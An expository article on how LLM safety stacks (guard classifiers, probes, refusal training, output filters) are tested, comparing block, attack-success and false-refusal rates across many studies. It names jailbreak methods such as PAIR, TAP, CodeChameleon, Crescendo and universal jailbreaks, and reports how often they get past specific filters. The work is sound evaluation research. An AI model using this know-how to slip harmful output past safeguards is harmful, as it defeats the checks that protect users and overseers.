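# Testing LLM Safety Components Separately, Against Classes of Attack, and Together

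## Safety components and the three ways to test them

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM trained on much of the public internet can write text that helps someone do harm, so companies that offer such models to the public add safety components, or safeguards. Each component is a mechanism that reduces harmful output, such as a filter on the model's answers. All the components around one deployed model, working together in a fixed order, form its safeguard stack.

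Attacks on these stacks come in two main forms. A jailbreak is a prompt that the user writes to get help the model should refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that somebody other than the user hides in material the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect the model. Companies, regulators and customers want to know how often such attacks get through the whole stack. Most published tests measure only one component or one list of known attacks, and it is far from obvious that their results predict that rate.

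### One request through the stack

An input filter checks a user's request before the chatbot's model answers it. Some filters compute simple statistics. One common kind measures how improbable the text is, which catches attacks that append gibberish to a request. Other filters are guard models, which are separate language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. If the filter blocks the request, the user gets a stock refusal and the chatbot's model never runs.

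A prompt that passes reaches the model, whose refusal training is also a safety component. The developer has trained the model on examples to decline certain kinds of request. This training makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same request can be refused once and answered the next time.

While the model processes the prompt, each of its layers computes activations, long lists of numbers that encode the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design for Google's Gemini models in which the probe turns the activations from one layer near the middle of the model into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing the answer. The best probe in that paper outperformed language-model classifiers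 at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) points out. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes inside a live model, gives an example with the threshold set at 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025 and the model went on to answer, while an insult scored 0.991 and the software stopped the answer after a single token. A lower threshold would catch milder insults but also stop a larger number of friendly remarks.

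The output filter examines the answer before the user sees it. Its job is easier in one respect because it can read any harmful text directly, but it has to wait for the model to write that text. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort external defences by whether they act before, during or after generation, and note that defences that read a model's internals need access that customers of a closed model do not have. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) divide the pipeline into six stages, starting with training and including separate steps that rewrite the prompt or the answer.

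Real stacks are less tidy than this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a family of models with refusal training. The two stronger models also have "activation classifiers", which are probes. When a probe fires, the system pauses output to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, so a probe never blocks anything by itself but only triggers a component that uses more compute. A two-tier monitor also scans conversations. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model reads these and blocks what breaks the policy. OpenAI also reviews accounts and can suspend them, which tests on single prompts can't measure.

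### What the rates count

Papers on this subject often use three rates. The block rate is the share of prompts a component stops, whether or not they would have produced harm. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer within a stated number of tries. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that go unanswered.

A safety component can block most harmful requests without reducing harm much. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) added a probe to Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The probe blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests, but attack success on those requests fell only from 7% to 3%, because the model rarely gave harmful answers to them even without the probe.

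The false refusal rate also depends on which refusals are counted. Wang and colleagues count the harmless prompts that the added defence flags. Alotaibi and Ahmed count every harmless prompt that gets no answer, including those the model itself refuses, because they reason that users do not care which component blocked them. Some such rate has to be reported alongside attack success, since a system that refuses everything gets a perfect security score. Companies knowingly accept some false refusals. Anthropic wrote of its Claude Fable 5.1 model that its classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses while the company worked on their accuracy.

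The phrase "within a stated number of tries" matters because an attack is more likely to succeed at least once when it is tried more times. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries with no improvement in the attack.

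But the formula overestimates because actual requests differ in difficulty. Luo and Han sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to six models, with four limits on the number of tries. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions.

| Tries per request | Formula at 1% per try | Measured, Llama 2 | Measured, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4% | 22.7% |
| 15 | 14.0% | 7% | 30.0% |
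| 36 | 30.4% | 9% | 34.3% |
| 80 | 55.2% | 9% | 36.8% |

For Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, the attack success rate starts close to the formula's prediction and then levels off. Presumably a few requests were easy and succeeded early, while the rest had almost no chance on any try.

Repetition works far better in other set-ups. Nguyen and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times, at an ordinary randomness setting. No request succeeded on a single try, but over 100 tries half succeeded at least once according to the stricter of their graders, and 42% did according to a rough reading by hand. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reached 83% on the same model by trying 160 plain requests 50 times each. That figure is generous, because they set the randomness very high and found that many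 of the requests were not really harmful. It was still close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak.

Comparisons of attack methods are misleading when the methods get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which two methods had success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate drew 392 answers per request and needed only one to be harmful, while the other drew a single answer. Even with a 1% chance of success per try, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

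The grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful, adds its own error. In the 100-repeat experiment, a crude grader that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success measured a success rate of 100%, while a stricter one measured 50%. Measured rates can differ even when the true rates and the grader's accuracy are the same. If a is the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is ta + f(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, with a grader that is right on 80% of answers from each. Because the grader errs differently on their answers, the first system appears to fail 60% of the time (t = 0.9, f = 0.3) and the second only 46% (t = 0.76, f = 0.16).

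### Three kinds of test

The simplest way to test a safety component is on its own. OpenAI runs its jailbreak evaluation of GPT-5.6 on the model with the production safeguards turned off. It tests the monitor separately on a set of deliberately difficult conversations, where the monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a later model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the earlier family. None of these numbers measures how often harm gets through the whole product, because the monitor may catch what the model answers, and the model may refuse requests that the monitor would have missed.

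A second approach is to run named attack classes against a component or a whole system. An attack class is a group of adversarial prompts built with the same general method, such as adding a meaningless suffix or wrapping the request in a story. The evaluator usually prepares the attacks in advance and does not change them in response to the defence. OpenAI tests its models on known prompt injections hidden in data from connected services, and the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Once scores reach the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish a good defence from a better one. In August 2026 OpenAI added results from an automated attacker that it trains to find new injections.

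Fixed prompts can also be used to test a complete product. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test run after the model's limited release using BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. The system refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. The test covered everything between the user and the answer, but it didn't include attempts to get around the safeguards.

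The most demanding test runs an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, against the assembled stack. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours in an automated search for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6, which are attack patterns that each work on most harmful requests in a domain. It then measured how many tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, an attacker could complete with the best jailbreak it found. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the stack in place, the attacker could complete 10.0% of tasks, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the stack.

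The search produced an attack that got 10% of the tasks past the stack. OpenAI then changed the defence and ran the same attack again, so the 0% shows only how the new defence performs against that attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same safeguards over several rounds, and its results are a better guide to what a new adaptive attack could do. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including the monitor's reasoning and live labels from the classifiers, so outsiders might not find jailbreaks as quickly.

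Developers now tend to run both fixed and adaptive tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra pairs regression tests, which repeat the jailbreaks from earlier rounds, with new automated attacks.

### Why evaluators test the parts

Even if only the adaptive test of the whole stack comes near the question people care about, the most obvious reason to run the other tests is that they take fewer resources. An evaluator can score an input filter on thousands of labelled prompts without running the protected model, and can measure its block rate without a grader. An adaptive search has to query the defence repeatedly. Alotaibi and Ahmed, working with small open models, found that calling their guard model on every candidate prompt took too much compute, so they had to check candidates in batches.

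Testing components separately also shows where a failure lies. When a harmful answer gets through four components, the overall attack success rate rises by the same amount whichever one was weakest, so an engineer can't use it to decide which one to retrain. A developer may also want the model itself to meet some standard even if the safeguards around it fail, which is why OpenAI runs its ordinary content evaluations without system-level safeguards.

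Fixed tests are also far easier to repeat. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the fixed attacks were byte-for-byte identical across three runs. Their searching attack, restarted three times against the same undefended model, succeeded on somewhat different requests each time, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. An engineer checking whether a change helped will therefore prefer the fixed list. But even with random sampling off, 6.3% of the model's answers changed when Alotaibi and Ahmed sent identical prompts again, because small rounding differences depend on which prompts the computer processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* similarly reports that a probe that reads the prompt gives steady verdicts, but one that reads the generated text can change its verdict when the text changes.

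A fixed list of prompts also helps buyers compare products, because every vendor's product can be tested on the same prompts. The result of an adaptive attack, by contrast, depends partly on the attacker's skill and how long they kept trying.

Outside researchers also have limited access. They can query a finished product, but they usually cannot switch off one component or see which one blocked a prompt, and the company may close their accounts for trying. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private testing organisations an interface that showed the classifiers' labels and the monitor's reasoning. Academic groups mostly have no such arrangement, so they test openly available components or build their own stacks. Luo and Han built their own and measured substantial gains from well-chosen combinations. They observe that earlier studies had largely evaluated defences in isolation.

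### Two components and one prompt

The case for stacking is that one component may catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same prompts. Let p1 and p2 be the miss rates of two components on the same set of harmful prompts, and let r be the correlation of their misses. The share of prompts that both miss is

joint miss rate = p1p2 + r√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2)).

The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of r. For two yes-or-no outcomes, r is the joint miss rate minus p1p2, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p1(1−p1)) and √(p2(1−p2)).

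Suppose an input filter misses 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts (p1 = 0.2) and a probe misses 100 (p2 = 0.1). If the misses are unrelated, r is 0 and the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 20 prompts. If r is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08, or 80 prompts. Four times as many prompts get past both components, although their individual miss rates haven't changed. The filter stops 800 of the full 1,000 prompts but only 20 of the 100 that the probe misses.

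Correlation reduces the value of a second component but doesn't eliminate it. Adding the probe to the filter still cuts the misses from 200 to 80. Adding the filter to the probe cuts them only from 100 to 80, which may not be worth the extra false refusals. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, with the stated aim of decorrelating them. Separate training is a reason to hope for a low r, but r still has to be measured.

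The identity holds only while both components judge the same input, and many stacks break that condition. Some components add a safety instruction to the prompt. Others scramble several copies of the prompt and take a vote over the model's answers. The next component then works on text or activations unlike any in the test that gave its miss rate, p2, and the old r describes pairs of judgements that never occur in the running system. An evaluator could measure both values again with the two components in place, but that is already a test of the assembled pair, so the formula is no longer needed to predict how the pair performs.

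The condition also fails when an attacker tunes one prompt against the filter and another against the probe. The two sets of misses then have no prompt in common, so their correlation is not the r in the formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three things: which requests get through when each component faces its own attack, how often two components fail on the same prompt, and what an attacker obtains from the assembled stack. An attacker targeting the assembled stack searches for prompts that every component misses, and those may be very rare among the prompts an evaluator used to calculate p1, p2 and r.

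## Guard classifiers scored on labelled prompts

To measure a miss rate like p1, an evaluator usually collects prompts labelled safe or unsafe, gives each one to the guard model alone, and compares the model's verdicts with the labels. Llama Guard, an early guard model that Meta published in 2023, suits this kind of test. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 model to classify a text as safe or unsafe and name the category of harm.

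### From a score to a rate

The guard's verdict usually comes from a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability the guard assigns to the word "unsafe". The evaluator picks a threshold, often 0.5, and counts every prompt that scores above it as flagged. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags, so the miss rate is 1 minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

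*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, IBM, 2025) tested 15 defences on 1,844 malicious and 9,543 benign prompts. Llama Guard 2 had a recall of 73.3% and a precision of 94.6%, which gives an F1 of 0.826. That means it flagged about 1,352 of the malicious prompts and about 77 of the benign ones, a false positive rate of 0.8%.

A lower threshold raises both recall and false positives. Some papers therefore report the AUC, which is the probability that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one. The AUC covers all thresholds, but a product has to use one. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a new guard model, uses a threshold of 0.5 for every guard it compares. It points out that tuning the threshold properly requires the real ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, which is often unknown.

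Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide whether a model flags too much or too little. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) scored general-purpose models and dedicated guards on seven datasets, each about half harmful and half benign. One general-purpose model flagged 85% of the benign items, and another missed 54% of the harmful ones. A low false positive rate also means little by itself, because a guard that flags almost nothing will have one. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, therefore highlights the best false positive rates only among guards with at least 50% recall.

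The labels can be wrong too. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists prompts that existing benchmarks label safe although they break the policy. Some of a guard's "false positives" may therefore be correct, but the paper's own classifier picked out these cases, so they don't show how common labelling errors are.

### New data and new rankings

Zizzo and colleagues then repeated their test on other datasets, containing 376 malicious and 10,327 benign prompts. The table gives the results for six of the defences. The IBM team trained the first three itself, without using any of the datasets in the second test.

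| Defence | Recall, first test | Recall, second test | F1, first test | F1, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (trained by the team) | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.970 | 0.672 |
| GPT-2 (trained by the team) | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.916 | 0.720 |
| Random forest (trained by the team) | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.762 | 0.565 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 0.911 | 0.560 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 0.826 | 0.474 |
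| Protect AI v2 | 21.7% | 55.1% | 0.348 | 0.561 |

Protect AI's detector scored far below Llama Guard 2 in the first test and above it in the second. Neither test is known to be closer to the data these two products were trained on, so the reversal shows only that they work better on different prompts.

F1 fell partly because malicious prompts made up only 3.5% of the second test, compared with 16% of the first, and a smaller share of malicious prompts lowers precision. For DeBERTa, a small Microsoft language model, precision dropped from 98% to 53%. If its recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, the smaller share would have lowered precision to about 89%. The rest of the drop reflects worse performance on the second test, where its false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.9%. Granite Guardian's recall improved even though its F1 fell from 0.911 to 0.560. Accuracy is an even less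 useful measure here, because a filter that never flags anything would be right on 96.5% of the second test, more often than Granite Guardian, which was right on 94.8%.

Zizzo and colleagues conclude that small classifiers can compete with much larger guards, at least on the available data. They suggest that public datasets may cover jailbreaks well enough for small classifiers to suffice, or may be too narrow to show an advantage that larger guards have.

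*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the second reading some support. It compares fine-tuned language models with classifiers that count words and short character sequences and need much less compute. The team pooled nine public prompt collections and first split the pool at random into training and test data. LightGBM, one of the word-counting classifiers, caught 95.9% of the malicious prompts, and Google's Gemma-2-2B caught 97.1%. When the team trained on four collections and tested on the other five, LightGBM caught only 26.0% and Gemma 66.5%. A third test used prompts from the same mixture as the training data, but with altered spelling and characters. There LightGBM did better than Gemma, catching 94.2% to Gemma's 55.7%.

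LightGBM gave 72% of the attacks in the unfamiliar collections a confidently benign score, so a small change of threshold would not have caught them. F1 was nearly useless in that test because 97% of the prompts were malicious. A filter that flags everything would score 0.985, higher than all eight classifiers in the main comparison. Mamba-130M caught 97.5% of the unfamiliar attacks, which Majhi and colleagues attribute to its ability to capture a prompt's meaning. But its training was also different and broader, so the result doesn't show how much was due to the model's design and how much to its data.

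*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) suggests why random splits inflate scores. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained probes on 18 datasets. The AUC was 0.996 with a random split but 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn for testing. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A simple classifier given the same activations identified the right dataset 89% of the time. Fomin does not attribute the whole gap to this shortcut, because removing 14 dataset-dependent features barely changed the AUC.

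Detectors can also lose accuracy when their training data leaves out some classes of attack. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector had 100% accuracy on a random test split, whose prompts shared templates with the training data. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% when training left out three classes of attack.

Guards also differ in which classes of attack they detect well. Fomin compared Llama Guard with Prompt Guard 2, a smaller Meta classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

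| Share of prompts flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Prompt injections hidden in other material | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% |
| Benign prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Which guard scores higher overall depends on the mix of prompts in the benchmark. On a benchmark made up half of plainly harmful requests and half of jailbreaks, Llama Guard would catch 63% and Prompt Guard 2 would catch 43%. If extraction attempts replaced the plainly harmful requests, Prompt Guard 2 would catch 74% and Llama Guard 22%. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly found that one guard's miss rate rose under a second family of attacks.

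The kind of error a guard makes most often can even change between benchmarks. Hu found that ShieldGemma, a Google guard whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items and raised relatively few false alarms. In *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guards on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, the ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision. A buyer who read only one of these papers could misjudge ShieldGemma's weakness.

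Wang and colleagues compared 13 guard set-ups on security (attack success and the share of attacks each guard let through), efficiency (added delay and memory) and utility (the false positive rate). They used nine kinds of attack, and the results again varied a great deal. The first version of Prompt Guard stopped all 1,000 jailbreaks from public collections, but let through 94% of those from an automated attack in which another language model writes and refines the prompts.

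GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before giving its verdict, was the most secure guard when checking prompts. It cut average attack success on Llama 3 from 23.7% to 13.5%. But it came last in the overall ranking, which weighted five measures equally, because it was slow and used a lot of memory. Prompt Guard came first despite letting through 60% of the attacks. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse would be unlikely to weight the five measures equally.

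### When harmful requests are rare

In most benchmarks the share of harmful prompts is far higher than a public chatbot is likely to see. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

On a balanced test of 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, a guard with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 9,500 of the harmful prompts and 100 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 99%. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, a rate chosen for illustration, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones, and the same guard would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999, so its precision would drop to 95/10,094, or about 0.9%.

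How much false positives matter depends on what the system does after a flag. If it only refuses the request, 1% of harmless requests go unanswered, which some companies might accept. If it suspends the account, about 105 harmless requests lead to a suspension for every harmful one. A design like OpenAI's, in which a fast classifier's flag triggers a slower check, can tolerate low precision in the first step as long as the operator can afford to run the second on every flagged request.

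For half the flags in this example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless request in 10,500. Common benchmarks are too small to confirm such a rate. Wang and colleagues used 1,805 harmless prompts in all. A guard with that rate would most likely flag none of them, but a guard with three times that rate would probably flag none either.

The best guard also changes with the share of harmful requests. Hu calculates an average loss per request as (1 − π)F + πλM, where π is the share of requests that are harmful, F is the false-alarm rate, M is the miss rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With λ = 1, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest loss of the general-purpose models whenever at most 5% of requests are harmful, even though it misses 54% of the harmful ones. This result reflects the choice of λ more than the quality of OLMo.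 At π = 1%, OLMo's loss is about 0.10, while a filter that never flags anything has a loss of 0.01. A developer who runs a guard on such traffic must think that a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and a higher λ makes OLMo's misses add much more to its loss.

### What a missed prompt leads to

Recall, like the block rate, does not depend on what the chatbot would have answered. Wang and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of two different models and sent the same 1,000 collected jailbreaks to each. Llama Guard let through 56.3% of them in both systems, so testing it alone would have shown no difference. But adding it cut attack success from 7.8% to 6.2% with Llama 3, and from 47.4% to 19.4% with Vicuna-13B, an older model that refuses much less. The same 437 blocked prompts therefore prevented about 16 harmful answers with Llama 3 and 280 with Vicuna-13B.

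Pass rates are also hard to compare between input and output filters. GuardReasoner let through 28.0% of attacks when it checked prompts and 14.1% when it checked answers, yet attack success on Llama 3 was nearly the same, at 13.5% and 14.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the output version overlaps more with the model's own refusals. A simpler explanation is that an input filter's pass rate includes prompts that the model then refuses, while an output filter's includes only harmful answers that reach the user, and so equals attack success.

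A benchmark of one guard also can't show whether another component would have caught what it missed. When two guards read the same prompts, their verdicts on each prompt can help answer this. Majhi and colleagues found that only 23% of the errors of Mamba and one of the low-compute classifiers overlapped on familiar data, and they describe the two as failing on disjoint inputs. Each classifier was wrong on about 4% of prompts, so unrelated errors would coincide on only 0.16%. If the 23% is a share of the prompts that at least one of them got wrong, both were wrong on about 1.5% of all prompts. The correlation r of their errors is then about 0.35, so a second classifier helps much less than it would if their errors were disjoint.

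Adding a component can lower the score. When Majhi and colleagues put a simple pattern-matching filter in front of LightGBM, F1 on familiar prompts fell from 0.968 to 0.909, presumably because the filter blocked harmless prompts that LightGBM would have passed. Labelled prompts were enough to measure this because both components read only the prompt. If a combination includes refusals or an output filter, the evaluator also has to run the chatbot, as Luo and Han did.

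### A theorem about prompt filters

Better training data might reduce many of these errors, but a good enough filter does not always exist, given an assumption from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

The theorem assumes a source of innocent prompts that is varied enough to produce a great many different ones. The filter's developer may train it on real data and query the language model, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights when it runs. The filter must also let innocent prompts through with high probability, since otherwise it could reject everything. Under these conditions, for any such source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than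 the model can tell these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

The cryptographic assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A sender can lock a message in such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can read it without a long computation of a set length. Cryptographers have candidate designs, whose security rests on further unproved assumptions. The puzzles matter because the model can run long enough to solve them and the filter can't. This difference is realistic, as developers want filters that use much less compute than the model they protect.

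Ball and colleagues prove that no general method can build a fast external filter that works for every possible model. They built a special model for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. To apply the theorem to Llama Guard in front of Llama 3, somebody would have to show that Llama 3 behaves like the constructed model. The theorem gives no miss rate for any real filter, and the failures in the studies above have more ordinary explanations, such as unfamiliar wording.

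Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety. They argue that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter is secure, but it does not show how often a particular filter fails.

They also prove a similar result for output filters. It holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model, but it relies on a model and a definition of harm that they constructed for the purpose. The theorem doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's activations and so aren't external filters in the theorem's sense.

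## The same attacks with content filters off and on

Testing a guard model on labelled prompts leaves out the chatbot it protects. In much of the research on jailbreaks, researchers leave out the filters instead and attack the model alone. The best attacks then get harmful answers more than 90% of the time, but they may still fail against a product that has filters.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured the same attacks with content filters off and on. They collected 417 harmful requests from public benchmarks and disguised them with ten published jailbreak methods. They tested five small open models (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen2.5) and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They ran nine of the methods on the open models and eight on the commercial ones, and used GPT-4 as the grader.

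The team then ran the prompts and answers through six filters, one at a time. Five of them checked both the prompt and the answer: Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, OpenAI's moderation service, InjecGuard (a detector for prompt injections) and o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model used as a judge). The sixth, GradSafe, checks only the prompt. It pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and examines the gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely.

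### Attack success and pass rate

The study reports a pass rate for each filter, the share of the 417 attack prompts where the filter flagged neither the prompt nor its answer. The table shows seven of the eight attacks on GPT-4o.

| Attack on GPT-4o | Attack success, no filter | Pass rate, OpenAI moderation | Pass rate, Llama Guard | Pass rate, GradSafe | Pass rate, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
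| Another model refines the prompt (PAIR) | 54% | 50% | 48% | 47% | 4% |
| Another model searches many versions (TAP) | 41% | 35% | 28% | 21% | 2% |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 36% | 50% | 17% | 90% | 3% |
| Request encoded in a programming task (CodeChameleon) | 71% | 41% | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 5% | 26% | 13% | 85% | 0% |
| Rewording inside a scenario (ReNeLLM) | 76% | 39% | 3% | 97% | 1% |
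| Gradual conversation (Crescendo) | 43% | 23% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The study's figures for the eighth attack are inconsistent. OpenAI's moderation service reportedly flagged 76% of the attack's prompts before the model ran, so at most 24% could have passed both checks, but the reported figure is 39%. A few other cells in the study have the same problem, so small differences between results are weak evidence.

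The pass rate includes prompts that get past the filter but that the model then refuses, so it differs from the attack success rate with the filter on. Nested stories, for example, have a pass rate of 85% with GradSafe but an attack success rate of 5%, because most of the prompts got past GradSafe and then failed against GPT-4o.

An attack on the filtered system succeeds only if the prompt passes the filter and the answer is harmful. The published rates don't measure how often both happen, but we can calculate limits from them. If s is the attack success rate without the filter and q is the pass rate, the success rate with the filter is at most the smaller of s and q, and at least s + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). Llama Guard cut the success rate of rewording attacks on GPT-4o from 76% to at most 3%. For prompts refined by another model, the success rate with the filter is between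 2% and 48%, so Llama Guard may have stopped nearly all the attacks that would have succeeded, or hardly any.

The evidence is much firmer for Mistral, because 98% of the searching method's attacks succeeded there without a filter. Llama Guard let 8% of the attacks through, so between 6% and 8% would have succeeded against Mistral and Llama Guard together. With OpenAI's moderation service, the range is 26% to 28%.

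Refusals may also help explain why Xin and colleagues found higher pass rates for the two Llama models, which resist attacks better. A model that refuses more often produces more harmless answers, which an output filter should let through. The study concluded instead that the attacks that do succeed against these models are stealthier. Under the searching attack, Llama Guard flagged 20% of Llama 3.1's answers and 69% of Mistral's, while the grader judged 31% and 98% harmful. Llama Guard therefore flagged about two-thirds as many answers as the grader for both models. It did flag fewer of the prompts aimed at Llama 3.1 (71%, against 87% for Mistral), so greater stealth may explain part of the difference.

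Whether a filter catches more in the prompts or in the answers depends on the attack, so testing only one of the two checks can mislead. When the request was encoded in a programming task, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of the prompts sent to GPT-4o but 59% of the answers, presumably because the answers were in ordinary language. 41% of the attempts passed both checks, so checking the prompts stopped nothing that checking the answers would have missed. For gradual conversations, Llama Guard flagged 95% of the inputs but only 11% of the answers.

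### Were earlier estimates too high?

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter, so earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks succeed in practice. The earlier rates may still be accurate for a model without filters, but they are overestimates if applied to a product that has them.

"At least one filter" is a weak standard, though. Prompt Guard flagged almost all of the attacks, but it also flagged all 417 harmless prompts that the team had matched by topic to the harmful ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Prompt Guard let through 60% of the attacks, so the two teams probably set it up differently.

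The evidence for the conclusion comes mainly from o3, which kept the pass rate at or below 4% for every attack in the table. It flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6% for Llama Guard. These prompts, such as a request about the history of bomb technology, were deliberately close to harmful ones, so both filters would probably flag fewer ordinary requests. But o3 took about 7 seconds per conversation, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard, and cost $9,600 per million conversations. A company that can't afford o3 for every request would get the weaker protection shown in the Llama Guard column, unless it reserved o3 for suspicious cases.

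The attacks were also poorly suited to testing the filters, because the team used each attack's official implementation, and most of these try to get an answer out of the model without regard to any filter. The attack called Adaptive, for example, adapts to the model, not to the filter. It succeeded on 99% of requests to Mistral, but Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service each caught essentially all of its prompts. An attacker who knew about the filter would switch to a less conspicuous method or revise the prompts until they passed. Xin and colleagues say that attacks not designed to evade filters are blocked most often, and that their query budget kept them from running large numbers of attempts.

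The study gives good evidence that many published success rates would fall sharply if someone replayed the same attacks against a filtered model. It doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed against such a model.

### Two small pipelines

Two other studies tested a model with and without a filter on harmful requests that used no jailbreak. Cisco's security model Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct has had little safety training. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave it 400 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The model refused or safely answered 92% of them on its own and 99% with Llama Guard added, so the number of failures fell from about 32 to about 4.

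That is a large improvement, but the safety test included no harmless prompts, so the 99% doesn't measure how many legitimate questions Llama Guard would block. This matters especially for a security model, because its legitimate users routinely ask about malware and break-ins.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev as a prompt filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Jev is a model that returns a probability in answer to a yes-or-no question set by the developer. The simple version of the filter blocked any prompt that Jev scored at 0.5 or above. The tiered version blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or above and passed those below 0.3. For scores in between, Qwen wrote an answer and Jev checked it.

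| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered version | 5.6% | 4.0% |

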